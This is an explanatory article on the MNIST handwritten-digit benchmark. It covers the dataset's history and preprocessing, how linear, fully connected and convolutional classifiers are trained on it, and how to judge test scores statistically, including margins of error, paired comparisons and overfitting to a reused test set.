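# The MNIST handwritten-digit benchmark: how networks classify it and what a score says about the function they learned

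## The MNIST digits and the task they set

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each labelled with the digit it shows. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in 1994 from handwriting samples gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The M stands for "modified". Researchers have used it ever since to train and compare programs that classify images, especially neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that are adjusted during training on examples.

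The task is easy by present standards. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) gives the best accuracy reached on the 10,000 standard test images as 99.87%, or 13 mistakes. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) notes that a wide range of networks now have error rates below 0.5%.

### From an image to 784 numbers

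Each image has 28 rows and 28 columns of pixels, 784 in total, and each pixel holds a whole number from 0 to 255. *The MNIST Database*, the web page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges that distributes the files, defines 0 as white background and 255 as black ink. Most image software uses the opposite convention, which is why MNIST digits so often appear as white on black. If people try a trained network on their own scanned handwriting without inverting the scan first, the network receives an image quite unlike its training data.

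The files store the pixels row by row. A row that crosses the stem of a 1 might look like this (the values are invented):

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 60 253 253 85 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Twenty-eight such rows, laid end to end, make one list of 784 numbers. If we count from zero, the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ is at position $28r + c$. If the row above is row 14, its four inked pixels are at positions 404 to 407, and the piece of stem directly below them is at 432 to 435. The list contains all the information in the picture, but pixels that touch vertically are 28 places apart, and a person reading the list would have a hard time recognising a 1. A classifier receives only this list as input, and the label is used only during training and scoring.

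### Where the digits came from

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues describe two sets of digits that LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used before MNIST. Twelve friends of the researchers wrote the 1,200 digits in the first set. Recognition programs soon passed 99% accuracy on it, and the group dropped it as too easy. The second set came from ZIP codes on US mail, with 7,064 digits for training and 2,007 for testing. Automatic cutting had made about 2% of the test digits unrecognizable, and once error rates fell to around 3%, comparisons between methods depended on about 60 mistakes.

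NIST's collection was much larger. According to Wagstaff, the Census Bureau asked the institute in the late 1980s for data to test machines that read handwritten forms. NIST had thousands of Census field staff fill in a form with room for 130 digits, thirteen of each, and collected more samples from 500 high-school students in Maryland as a harder test. It then ran a competition, and by its count 29 groups from North America and Europe answered the first call. Contestants trained their systems on the Census employees' digits, and NIST scored them on the students' digits.

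Many of the contestants had measured error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training data, and were surprised to do much worse on the real test. The training digits came from paid census workers and the test digits from what LeCun and colleagues called "uncooperative high school students", and some of the students' digits were very ambiguous. The handwriting may not have been the only difference, since NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms.

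This made learning methods hard to compare, because a poor score on the students' digits could mean that a method had learned badly, or only that students write differently from census workers. MNIST's creators therefore mixed the two groups. They put the digits of 250 students in a new training set and those of the other 250 in a new test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 images with Census employees' digits from separate stretches of the NIST files. No writer appears in both sets. They later cut the test set to 10,000 images. Yadav and Bottou (2019) suggest in *Cold Case* that they may have done so because computers of the time were slow to process so much data.

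Mixing the two groups made comparisons fairer, but it also removed the problem that contestants had handled badly, which was reading handwriting from a group the network had not trained on. An MNIST score measures how well a network reads handwriting from new people in the two groups it trained on, and by design the test doesn't cover a third group.

### Scaling and centring

NIST's originals were 128 by 128 pixels, each either black or white. MNIST's creators shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels while keeping its proportions, which produced the greys. For example, a digit 60 pixels tall and 39 wide shrinks by a factor of three to 20 by 13, so each new pixel covers a block of nine old ones. If four of the nine were black, the new pixel has a value of about four ninths of 255, or 113. Blocks that mix black and white occur mostly along the edges of strokes, so most of the greys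 lie there.

The second step placed the digit in the 28 by 28 frame so that its centre of mass fell in the middle. The centre of mass is the average position of the ink, with darker pixels counting for more. For a pixel of value $p$ in row $r$, the vertical coordinate is

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum r\,p}{\sum p}$$

with both sums running over all pixels, and the horizontal coordinate works the same way with columns. A 6 carries most of its ink in the lower loop, so its centre of mass lies below the middle of its outline, and the whole digit ends up a little higher in the frame than a person centring by eye would put it. (A rounding error also left the average digit half a pixel off centre.)

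Both steps remove variation that a classifier would otherwise have to handle, by making the digits similar in size and placing them near the middle of the image. Since each digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, at least 384 of the 784 pixels are zero in every image. LeCun and colleagues warn that some methods, especially those that compare an image with stored templates, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their outline instead, and they ask people who do this to say so when they publish.

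### What the 2019 reconstruction found

The exact code for these steps was lost, along with the record of who wrote which digit. Yadav and Bottou recovered most of what was lost. They wrote their own version of the processing from the published description and paired each of their images with the closest MNIST image. They used the worst pairs to guess how the original program differed from theirs, revised their version, and repeated this until the two sets nearly matched. They could then trace each MNIST digit to its writer. They also rebuilt the 50,000 discarded test images, on which networks make slightly more errors.

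The table combines their counts of images with Wagstaff's total of 539 training writers.

| | High-school students | Census employees |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29,050 images, 250 writers | 30,950 images, 289 writers |
| Test set | 5,001 images, at most 250 writers | 4,999 images, 48 writers |

The bottom right cell is surprising because half the test set is a consecutive run of NIST images by only 48 people, at about 104 digits each. Yadav and Bottou consider whether so few writers make the score statistically unreliable, but they are not very worried, because these images are so clean that they add little to the total error. This also means that the overall accuracy is an average over an easy half and a harder one. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes on the test set, for an accuracy of 99%. If nearly all of them are on the students' digits, its error rate is close to 2% on the students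 and close to zero on the Census employees.

Published descriptions disagree about the order of the test set's two halves, which matters for scoring them separately. The creators' page puts the clean digits first. Yadav and Bottou found the students' digits first, and their evidence is better because they matched the images one by one. They also found that the training file mostly alternates between a random student's digit and the next digit in a long run by a single Census employee, so about half of any short stretch is likely to be by one person. They advise shuffling the images before training.

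### Classifiers and the functions they learn

A classifier, for MNIST, is any rule that takes an image and returns one of the ten labels. It need not be a good rule: "always answer 1" is a classifier. About the simplest one that works is the linear classifier, which computes a score for each digit $k$,

$$s_k = b_k + w_{k,1}x_1 + w_{k,2}x_2 + \dots + w_{k,784}x_{784}$$

and answers with the digit whose score is highest. Here $x_1$ to $x_{784}$ are the pixel values, each weight $w$ sets how much a pixel counts for or against the digit, and $b_k$ is a constant. Ten digits with 784 weights and one constant each make 7,850 numbers, and training means choosing them with the help of labelled examples. The idea is older than MNIST by decades. Hardt and Recht describe the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, which read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400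 light sensors, sorted them into two classes by a weighted sum of this kind, and adjusted its weights whenever it got one wrong.

Once training ends, the classifier's weights and constants stay fixed, and they determine an answer for every possible image. This complete rule from images to outputs is the learned function. If the linear classifier is given a blank image, all the pixel values are zero, so the weights have no effect and the answer is the digit with the largest constant $b_k$. No training image was blank, and nobody decided which digit a blank should count as. The answer is a by-product of constants that training chose for other reasons. The classifier also assigns a digit to a patch of television static or a photograph of a shoe shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, because the ten digits are its only possible answers.

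The blank, the static and the shoe all belong to the input space, the set of all possible 28 by 28 images with pixel values from 0 to 255. It also contains every 4 that anyone could write at this size, and every version of those 4s with one pixel changed. MNIST's 70,000 images are a tiny fraction of this space.

The MNIST images come from one particular process, with these writers, this form, this scanning and this centring. Such a process is usually called the data distribution. A 4 drawn with a finger on a phone comes from a different distribution, even if a person would see nothing odd about it. The NIST competition showed how much such a change can affect an error rate. Researchers normally treat MNIST's training and test images as independent random draws from a single distribution. This is an approximation, given the consecutive run of digits by 48 people.

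MNIST has 60,000 training images, used to fit the classifier's parameters, and 10,000 test images, kept back to score it. A program that stored the training images with their labels and guessed on everything else would be right about every training image but only about one new image in ten, so a high training score is weak evidence that a classifier can read new digits. Testing on separate data goes back at least to about 1960, when, according to Hardt and Recht, Woody Bledsoe took characters by 50 writers, fitted his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. It got about 60% wrong. MNIST also uses different writers for its training and test sets, since a network tested on writers it had trained on could score well by having learned their habits.

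Test accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the classifier labels correctly, and test error is the rest. If $f$ is the learned function, $x_i$ the $i$-th test image and $y_i$ its label, then

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } f(x_i) = y_i}{10{,}000}$$

LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12%, or 1,200 mistakes, for a linear classifier. They list 0.95%, or 95 mistakes, for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network that applies the same small filters at every position of the image.

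Test accuracy depends on the learned function at exactly 10,000 points of the input space, so different functions can have the same score. For example, given any network $f$, let $g$ be a classifier that answers 3 if all four corner pixels contain ink and otherwise answers as $f$ does. Every MNIST digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, so no image in the training or test set can have ink in all four corners of its 28 by 28 frame. The two classifiers therefore agree on all 70,000 images, and MNIST scores cannot distinguish them even though they are different functions.

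Somebody added that instruction on purpose, but ordinary training also fixes a network's answer for every image outside the data, and nobody checks those answers. Two networks with different designs, or with different random numbers at the start, may answer those images differently even if both score above 99%. The score tests each learned function on only 10,000 images from one narrow process, which leaves open what anyone can conclude from it about the function on all other images.

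## Training a network to classify the digits

A linear classifier computes its ten scores directly from the pixels. A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), first computes one or more layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and then computes the scores from those. A common small network for MNIST has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs. The beginner's tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, uses this network and adds dropout, which sets a random fifth of the hidden units to zero at each training step.

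Each hidden unit has a constant and one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so the 128 hidden units have 128 × 785 = 100,480 parameters. Each output has a constant and one weight for each hidden unit, which adds 10 × 129 = 1,290. The total is 101,770, about thirteen times as many as the linear classifier has, and nearly 99% of them belong to the hidden units.

### From pixels to probabilities

Most people first divide the pixel values by 255, so that every input lies between 0 and 1. Hidden unit $j$ then computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

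$$z_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad h_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The second operation is the ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". To see it with numbers, imagine a hidden unit with a constant of 0.1 and weights of zero everywhere except on four neighbouring pixels, where a row of the image crosses the stem of a 4. If the pixels hold 60, 253, 253 and 85, and their weights are 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 and −0.4, the sum is

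$$0.1 + 0.2(0.235) + 1.0(0.992) + 1.0(0.992) - 0.4(0.333) \approx 2.0$$

The sum is positive, so the unit outputs 2.0. A real hidden unit computes its output the same way, but with weights on all 784 pixels.

Without the ReLU, the network could compute nothing that a linear classifier can't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of the pixels is still a weighted sum of the pixels. In a linear classifier, a given pixel counts for or against a 4 by the same amount in every image. With the ReLU, a hidden unit contributes only on images where its sum is positive, so a pixel's effect can depend on the rest of the image.

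The outputs are ten further weighted sums, this time of the hidden units:

$$s_k = c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{128} v_{kj}\,h_j$$

These raw scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the ten values add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The highest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. The calculation from pixels to probabilities is called the forward pass, and the learned function is this calculation with the trained parameters.

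### One training step with numbers

Training starts from small random weights, with which the network gets about one image in ten right. To improve them, we need a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct digit $y$:

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

The loss is zero if the network gives the correct digit a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives one half, and 4.6 if it gives one in a hundred, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most.

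Suppose there are only three digits, 4, 7 and 9, and the network receives an image of a 4. Its logits are 1.0, 0.0 and 2.0, so it classifies the image as a 9.

| Digit | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |

The loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The target is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The gradient in the last column is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit rises, and it turns out to be simply the probability minus the target. This follows from writing the loss in terms of the logits,

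$$L = -s_y + \ln \sum_m e^{s_m}$$

and differentiating. The second term gives $p_k$ for every digit, and the first subtracts 1 for the correct digit only.

A negative gradient means raising the logit would lower the loss. The step should therefore raise the logit for 4 and lower the other two, mostly the one for 9. Training can change the logits only by changing the parameters that produce them.

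Take the hidden unit that output 2.0, and suppose its weight toward the logit for 4 is 0.30. Any increase in this weight raises the logit by twice as much, so the gradient for the weight is −0.755 × 2.0 = −1.51. The training rule moves every weight a small distance against its gradient:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which the person training the network chooses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.30 to 0.451. By the same rule, the unit's weight toward 7 falls by 0.018 and its weight toward 9 falls by 0.133.

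If we change only these three weights and run the same image through again, the logits for 4, 7 and 9 are 1.30, −0.04 and 1.73. The probability of a 4 rises from 24% to 36%, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 1.03. The network still classifies the image as a 9, but less confidently.

### Backpropagation, minibatches and epochs

The 100,480 parameters in the first layer affect the loss only through the hidden units. Backpropagation computes all the gradients with about as much computation as a few forward passes, by working from the outputs back toward the pixels and reusing earlier results. Finding each first-layer gradient separately, by changing one parameter slightly and running the image through again, would take a hundred thousand forward passes for a single step.

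It first finds how the loss depends on each hidden unit's output, by adding up that unit's effects on the logits:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,v_{kj}$$

where $t_k$ is the target. Say that our hidden unit's weights toward 4, 7 and 9 were 0.30, −0.20 and 0.50 before the step. The sum is −0.755(0.30) + 0.090(−0.20) + 0.665(0.50) = 0.088. It is positive because the unit pushes up the logit for 9 more than the logit for 4, so on this image a lower output would be better.

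The next step back multiplies this number by each pixel's value. For a pixel of 253, or 0.992 after scaling, the gradient is 0.087, so the pixel's weight falls from 1.0 to about 0.991. If the unit's weighted sum had been negative, the ReLU would have output zero, and none of the unit's weights would have changed on this image.

A blank pixel has a value of zero, so its weights have a gradient of zero. If a pixel is blank in all 60,000 training images, its 128 weights keep their random starting values, unless the training method also shrinks all weights, as some do. These weights have no effect on images that leave the pixel blank, but they affect the network's answer if a later image has ink there. Two networks with different random starts could respond differently to that ink, and nothing in the training data would correct either of them.

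In practice, each step averages the gradients from a minibatch of images, because a single image gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights and using all 60,000 would be slow. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used minibatches of 120 images, which made 500 steps per epoch, and trained each network for 150 epochs. Accuracy hardly improved after that, although a typical network still varied between about 23 and 41 mistakes during the last hundred epochs.

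### What a convolutional network adds

An MLP treats the image as a list of 784 pixel values, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the pixels into a random order, the same for every image, a person could no longer read the digits, but an MLP would learn them just as well. It also has separate weights for every position, so what it learns about a stroke in one place doesn't carry over to the same stroke three pixels to the right.

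A convolutional network, or CNN, uses small filters instead. A filter is a grid of weights, say 3 by 3, that the network applies at every position in the image, computing a weighted sum each time. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, and the filter crosses the stem from earlier, whose rows read 0, 60, 253, 253, 85, 0. When the filter is centred on the 60, it covers the columns 0, 60 and 253, and its output after scaling is 3 × 0.992, or about 3.0. On blank paper the output is zero. On the right-hand edge of the stem it is about −3.0, which a ReLU turns into zero. The filter therefore responds strongly to the left edges of vertical strokes anywhere in the image.

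The results at all positions form a new image called a feature map. A layer usually has several filters, and each produces its own map. If the digit moves three pixels to the right, the same responses appear three pixels further right in the map, as long as nothing runs off the edge. Using the same weights at every position also reduces the number of parameters. Six filters of 5 by 5 weights, with a constant each, have 156 parameters, compared with 100,480 for the first layer of our MLP.

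Max pooling then shrinks each map by replacing every 2 by 2 block of values with the largest one, so a 28 by 28 map becomes 14 by 14. If a strong response moves by one pixel but stays inside its block, the pooled value doesn't change.

Both ideas suit handwriting. MNIST's centring puts whole digits in roughly the same place, but the positions of their parts still vary. The top stroke of a 7 may be long or short, and the loop of a 9 may be wide or narrow. A filter that helps with one writer's loop is likely to help with another's a few pixels away.

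A network can reach high accuracy on MNIST without pooling. An and colleagues left it out, and their three designs averaged between 99.67% and 99.69%. Three designs that were more conventional and used max pooling averaged from 99.53% to 99.64%. The best of these had more convolutional layers than the other two and misclassified only about four more images than the comparable network without pooling.

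### LeNet-5

Most of this is modeled on LeNet-5, which LeCun's group at AT&T published in 1998. It takes an MNIST image padded with a blank border to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through seven layers.

| Layer | Output | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 5 × 5 filters | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| Pooling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 |
| Convolution, 5 × 5 filters | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
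| Pooling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 |
| Fully connected | 120 units | 48,120 |
| Fully connected | 84 units | 10,164 |
| Comparison with stored pictures | 10 scores | 0 |

These add up to exactly 60,000 parameters, with fewer than 3% in the convolution and pooling layers. Most of LeNet-5's parameters are still in ordinary fully connected layers, but those layers receive feature maps instead of raw pixels.

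Some of the design is unusual today. The network used a smooth S-shaped function where current networks have a ReLU, its pooling took averages, and it had no softmax. The designers made a stylised 7-by-12-pixel picture of each digit by hand, with one pixel for each of the 84 units in the second-to-last layer. The network classified an image as the digit whose picture was closest to the values of those units.

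LeNet-5's test error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes through the training images. Adding randomly shifted, stretched and slanted copies of the training digits lowered the error to 0.8%. Some of the 82 images the network still got wrong are ambiguous, but people can easily read several of the others.

Adding altered copies of the training images, called augmentation, helps an MLP even more. LeCun and colleagues list a 2003 MLP with 800 hidden units whose error fell from 1.6% to 0.7% when its training images included copies with gently bent strokes. A convolutional network from the same work had an error of 0.4% with such copies. By 2010 a much larger MLP had reached 0.35%, and a deep convolutional network matched it a year later. *APAC* (2015), a paper on classification with augmented data, reports errors of 0.26% for a single MLP and 0.23% for a single convolutional network, a difference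 of three test images.

A network can get its tolerance for shifted and bent strokes from its design or from its training data, and among the highest test scores there is little difference between the two. In *APAC*, the CNN and the MLP each had the correct digit among their first two choices for every test image but one, and the exception was the same image for both. But a CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, while an MLP has to learn separate weights for each position from altered copies of the training images. There is little reason to expect the same agreement on images unlike those copies.

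### How far simple methods get

In *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*, a blog post of November 2015, a programmer who had been training networks on MNIST tried some much simpler methods for comparison. The first one averages all the training images of each digit, which gives ten blurry templates. It multiplies a test image by each template pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and picks the digit with the largest total. This got 8,236 of the 10,000 test images right. (The images need scaling to the same overall strength first. Without that, accuracy was about 60%.)

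The nearest-neighbour method doesn't even make templates. It measures the distance between a test image $x$ and every training image $x'$,

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{784}(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

and copies the label of the closest one. It got 96.7% right. The programmer then reduced each image to 30 numbers that describe the main ways in which the images vary, and took a majority vote among the three nearest. Accuracy rose to 97.38%, and the computing time fell from about 25 minutes to half a minute.

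| Method | Year | Test error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean templates | 2015 | 17.64% | *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* |
| Linear classifier | 1998 | 12.0% | LeCun and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours | 1998 | 5.0% | LeCun and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbour | 2015 | 3.3% | *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* |
| Three nearest neighbours, 30 numbers per image | 2015 | 2.62% | *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* |
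| MLP, 300 hidden units | 1998 | 4.7% | LeCun and colleagues |
| MLP, 800 hidden units | 2003 | 1.6% | LeCun and colleagues |
| LeNet-5, no augmentation | 1998 | 0.95% | LeCun and colleagues |
| Single CNN, augmentation | 2015 | 0.23% | *APAC* |
| Nine CNNs voting, chosen by test accuracy | 2020 | 0.09% | An and colleagues |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with softmax and cross-entropy. LeCun and colleagues don't report a separate figure for it, so the table uses the 12% error for a linear classifier instead. The error rates in the two MLP rows differ by a factor of three. The number of hidden units is probably not the main reason, since an MLP with 1,000 hidden units still had an error of 4.5% in 1998. Most of the gain must have come from better training.

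The 0.09% error in the last row is the best result that its own researchers have published in full, but selection on the test set makes it lower than one should expect on new digits. *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025) still cites it as the lowest reported error. It also beats the 99.87% accuracy that Wagstaff gives as the record, and the best earlier ensembles in *MNIST-NET10* (2020), which made between 13 and 21 mistakes. An and colleagues saved each network at the epoch with its best test score, grouped the networks in threes, kept the ten groups of each design that scored highest on the test set, and combined those. The best combination made 9 mistakes, while random combinations of groups averaged about 19 and a single network made about 31.

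The top of the table matters more for judging an ordinary network. The nearest-neighbour method only subtracts pixels, without computing anything that corresponds to a stroke or a loop, yet it classifies about 97% of digits correctly. *Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference* (2026) gives a similar accuracy, 96.73%, for a quite different method, a Tsetlin machine that combines the votes of 200 logical rules about the pixels. In the lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a simple convolutional network scores slightly above 98%. A score of 97% or 98% alone therefore can't show that a network does anything more sophisticated than comparing images with stored examples.

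A linear classifier made 1,200 mistakes on MNIST in 1998, and a good single CNN now makes about 30, so the CNN must compute something on the other 1,170 or so images that a linear classifier doesn't. A commenter on the blog post *Omniscaling to MNIST* argues that the digits are easy enough for logistic regression, and that networks trained on them therefore often do nothing interesting. Given the difference in mistakes, that claim seems too strong.

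Still, even an error below 1% doesn't show what a classifier has learned, because methods that work in very different ways reach or exceed 99% accuracy. LeCun and colleagues list a nearest-neighbour method from 2007 with an error of 0.52%, which let one image bend a little to fit another before measuring the distance between them. They also list a large convolutional network from the same year that used random features instead of learned ones and had an error of 0.89%, slightly better than the original LeNet-5. *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024) reports 99% accuracy for a technique borrowed from quantum physics and says that reaching this level is not a challenge.

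### What training costs now

In 1998, training LeNet-5 for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports training a deep network for more than 50 epochs in a few minutes on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. *Omniscaling to MNIST* (2025 or later) reports training 256 models in parallel for 10 epochs each on one A100, a data-centre processor, in 15 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds per model. Training in parallel helps because a single MNIST network is too small to use the processor fully.

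Training a network on MNIST takes so little compute that anyone can judge a design by a few hundred trained networks instead of one. Starting each from different random weights shows how much their scores vary and how often they classify the same image differently.

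## How to read a test score

If a network misclassifies 100 of the 10,000 test images, its test error is 1%. Those images are already labelled, so the score is useful only as an estimate of the network's error rate on new images from the same data distribution. The test set is a sample, like the people surveyed in an opinion poll, so the first thing to know about the score is its margin of error.

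### The margin of error

Call the network's true error rate $p$. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the network gets test image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the images are independent random draws, each $e_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The test error $\hat p$ is the average of $n$ such numbers, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. With many images its distribution is close to a bell curve, which means that about 95% of test sets would give a result within two standard deviations of $p$. We don't know $p$, but we can put the observed error in its place:

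$$\hat p \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.01 \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.002$$

The 95% interval is therefore 1% plus or minus 0.2 points, or 100 mistakes plus or minus 20. The same formula explains why LeCun and colleagues were uncomfortable with their ZIP code digits. An error rate of 3% on 2,007 images is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.8 points, too wide a margin to separate most of the methods they wanted to compare.

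The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few mistakes. For 13 mistakes, the formula gives a range of 6 to 20, while an exact calculation gives about 7 to 22.

The assumption that the images are independent is also shaky, since 48 people wrote half of them. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists every mistake that four of the best classifiers of the time made on the test set. One of them, a convolutional network, made 42 mistakes, 18 of them in the Census employees' half. Eight of those 18 lie within a run of 244 consecutive images, roughly the work of three people. If the mistakes were spread evenly, we would expect about one in a run of that length. Some writers' digits are hard for this network, so a test set with 48 other Census employees could have changed its score by more than the formula implies.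 The real margin is probably somewhat wider than 0.2 points, though 42 mistakes are too few to tell how much wider.

A more cautious calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is far from its true value:

$$P\left(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To get 95% certainty, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$:

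$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

For 10,000 images the margin is about 1.4 points, seven times as wide as the previous one. Most of the difference comes from ignoring the observed error rate. The bound has to hold even for a classifier that is wrong half the time, whose score varies most by chance, so the margin doesn't narrow for a network that is almost always right. But the bound doesn't assume a bell curve, and it holds for any number of images.

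The bound also extends to several classifiers, provided we fix them before looking at the test set. With $k$ classifiers, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times the bound for one classifier. For 1,000 classifiers, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points, because it depends on $k$ only through a logarithm.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

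Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. Their separate intervals are about 172 to 228 and 144 to 196. Because both classifiers were tested on the same images, the overlap between these intervals doesn't make the result a tie. An image so badly written that both classifiers miss it raises both error counts and is no evidence of which is better. To compare them, we need only the images that exactly one of them gets right.

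Yadav and Bottou work through this case. They suppose that the first classifier misses 40 images that the second gets right, and the second misses 10 that the first gets right. The other 160 mistakes are common to both. If the two were equally good, each of the 50 disputed images would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The actual difference is 30, more than four standard deviations. In general, if $n_{12}$ counts the images that only the first classifier misses and $n_{21}$ those that only the second misses, we can call the first one worse with 95% confidence when

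$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

For the example the right-hand side is 12, so the second classifier is clearly better.

Yadav and Bottou add that a lead of four images can be statistically significant. Their formula gives this result if the better classifier makes no mistake that the other avoids. An exact test requires a lead of five, because four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads one time in sixteen, which is more than 5%.

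The same lead is weaker evidence when the classifiers make different mistakes. Keysers' network made 42 mistakes, and a nearest-neighbour method that lets images bend before comparing them made 54. Only 17 images appear on both of his lists of mistakes. The network alone missed 25 and the other method alone missed 37, so there are 62 disputed images, and the network's lead of 12 is just short of the 13 or so that the formula requires. Keysers resampled the test set many times and estimated a 92% probability that the network is really better.

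His lists also bear on whether a high score determines what a classifier does. The four classifiers had error rates between 0.42% and 0.63%, but all four got the same image wrong in only eight cases. So even on the test images, where good classifiers agree most easily, they differed on most of the images that any of them got wrong.

A paired test compares two trained networks, but people usually want to compare two designs. That is harder because the same design gives a different network each time it is trained. The final score depends on when training stops and on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. Late in training, the score of An and colleagues' typical network swung by up to about 18 mistakes. These swings came entirely from training, since the test images stayed the same. If we train two designs once each and one makes ten fewer mistakes,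 that may only be because we stopped its training at a good epoch.

The remedy is to train each design several times and compare the averages. If the number of mistakes in a single run has a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $m$ runs has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{m}$. For example, with $s = 4$ and ten runs of each design, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.8 mistakes. More runs reduce this, but they don't reduce the effect of luck in the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same images.

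A method with no randomness can also get different images wrong when its training set changes. Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer (2022) describe such a method in *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier*. It compares each small window of an image with the same window in the training images and adds up the distances. When they cut the training set from 60,000 to 50,000 images, the number of mistakes rose only from 106 to 112, but 22 images went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

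### When everybody uses the same test set

The calculations so far assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network. People have used MNIST's test images this way for decades, often without meaning to. They try a design, see the test score, change something and try again.

If 1,000 classifiers all have a true error rate of exactly 1% and make unrelated mistakes, they will average about 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of about 10. The luckiest will make about 68. If somebody publishes only that one, the reported error will be 0.68%, but the classifier will still get about 1% of new digits wrong.

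The error can be much larger if each new classifier makes use of earlier scores. Hardt and Recht show how to produce such an error deliberately in a task with two classes. They generate $k$ classifiers that guess at random, keep those that score above 50% on a test set of $n$ images, and let them vote. Each one has a slight advantage on these images, and the vote combines the advantages. The final classifier still guesses on new images, but its test score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. For classifiers fixed in advance, the possible error grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. In the worst case, a test score stops being informative once the number of attempts approaches the number of images. If we count everyone's attempts, MNIST passed that point long ago.

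The 50,000 recovered test digits made it possible to check how much damage this had done, because almost nobody had used them. Yadav and Bottou trained a range of classifiers on the usual training set and tested each one on both the usual test digits and the recovered ones.

| Classifier | Error on the usual 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
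| MLP, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks voting | 0.24% | 0.32% |

(A support vector machine looks for the widest possible gap between classes. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks designed for photographs.)

Every classifier did worse on the recovered digits. LeNet-5's error rose by about a third, from 0.82% to 1.08%, which is outside the interval of 0.2 points around the old error. But their ranking hardly changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they had been only four mistakes apart. The best number of neighbours and settings for the support vector machine were the same on both sets.

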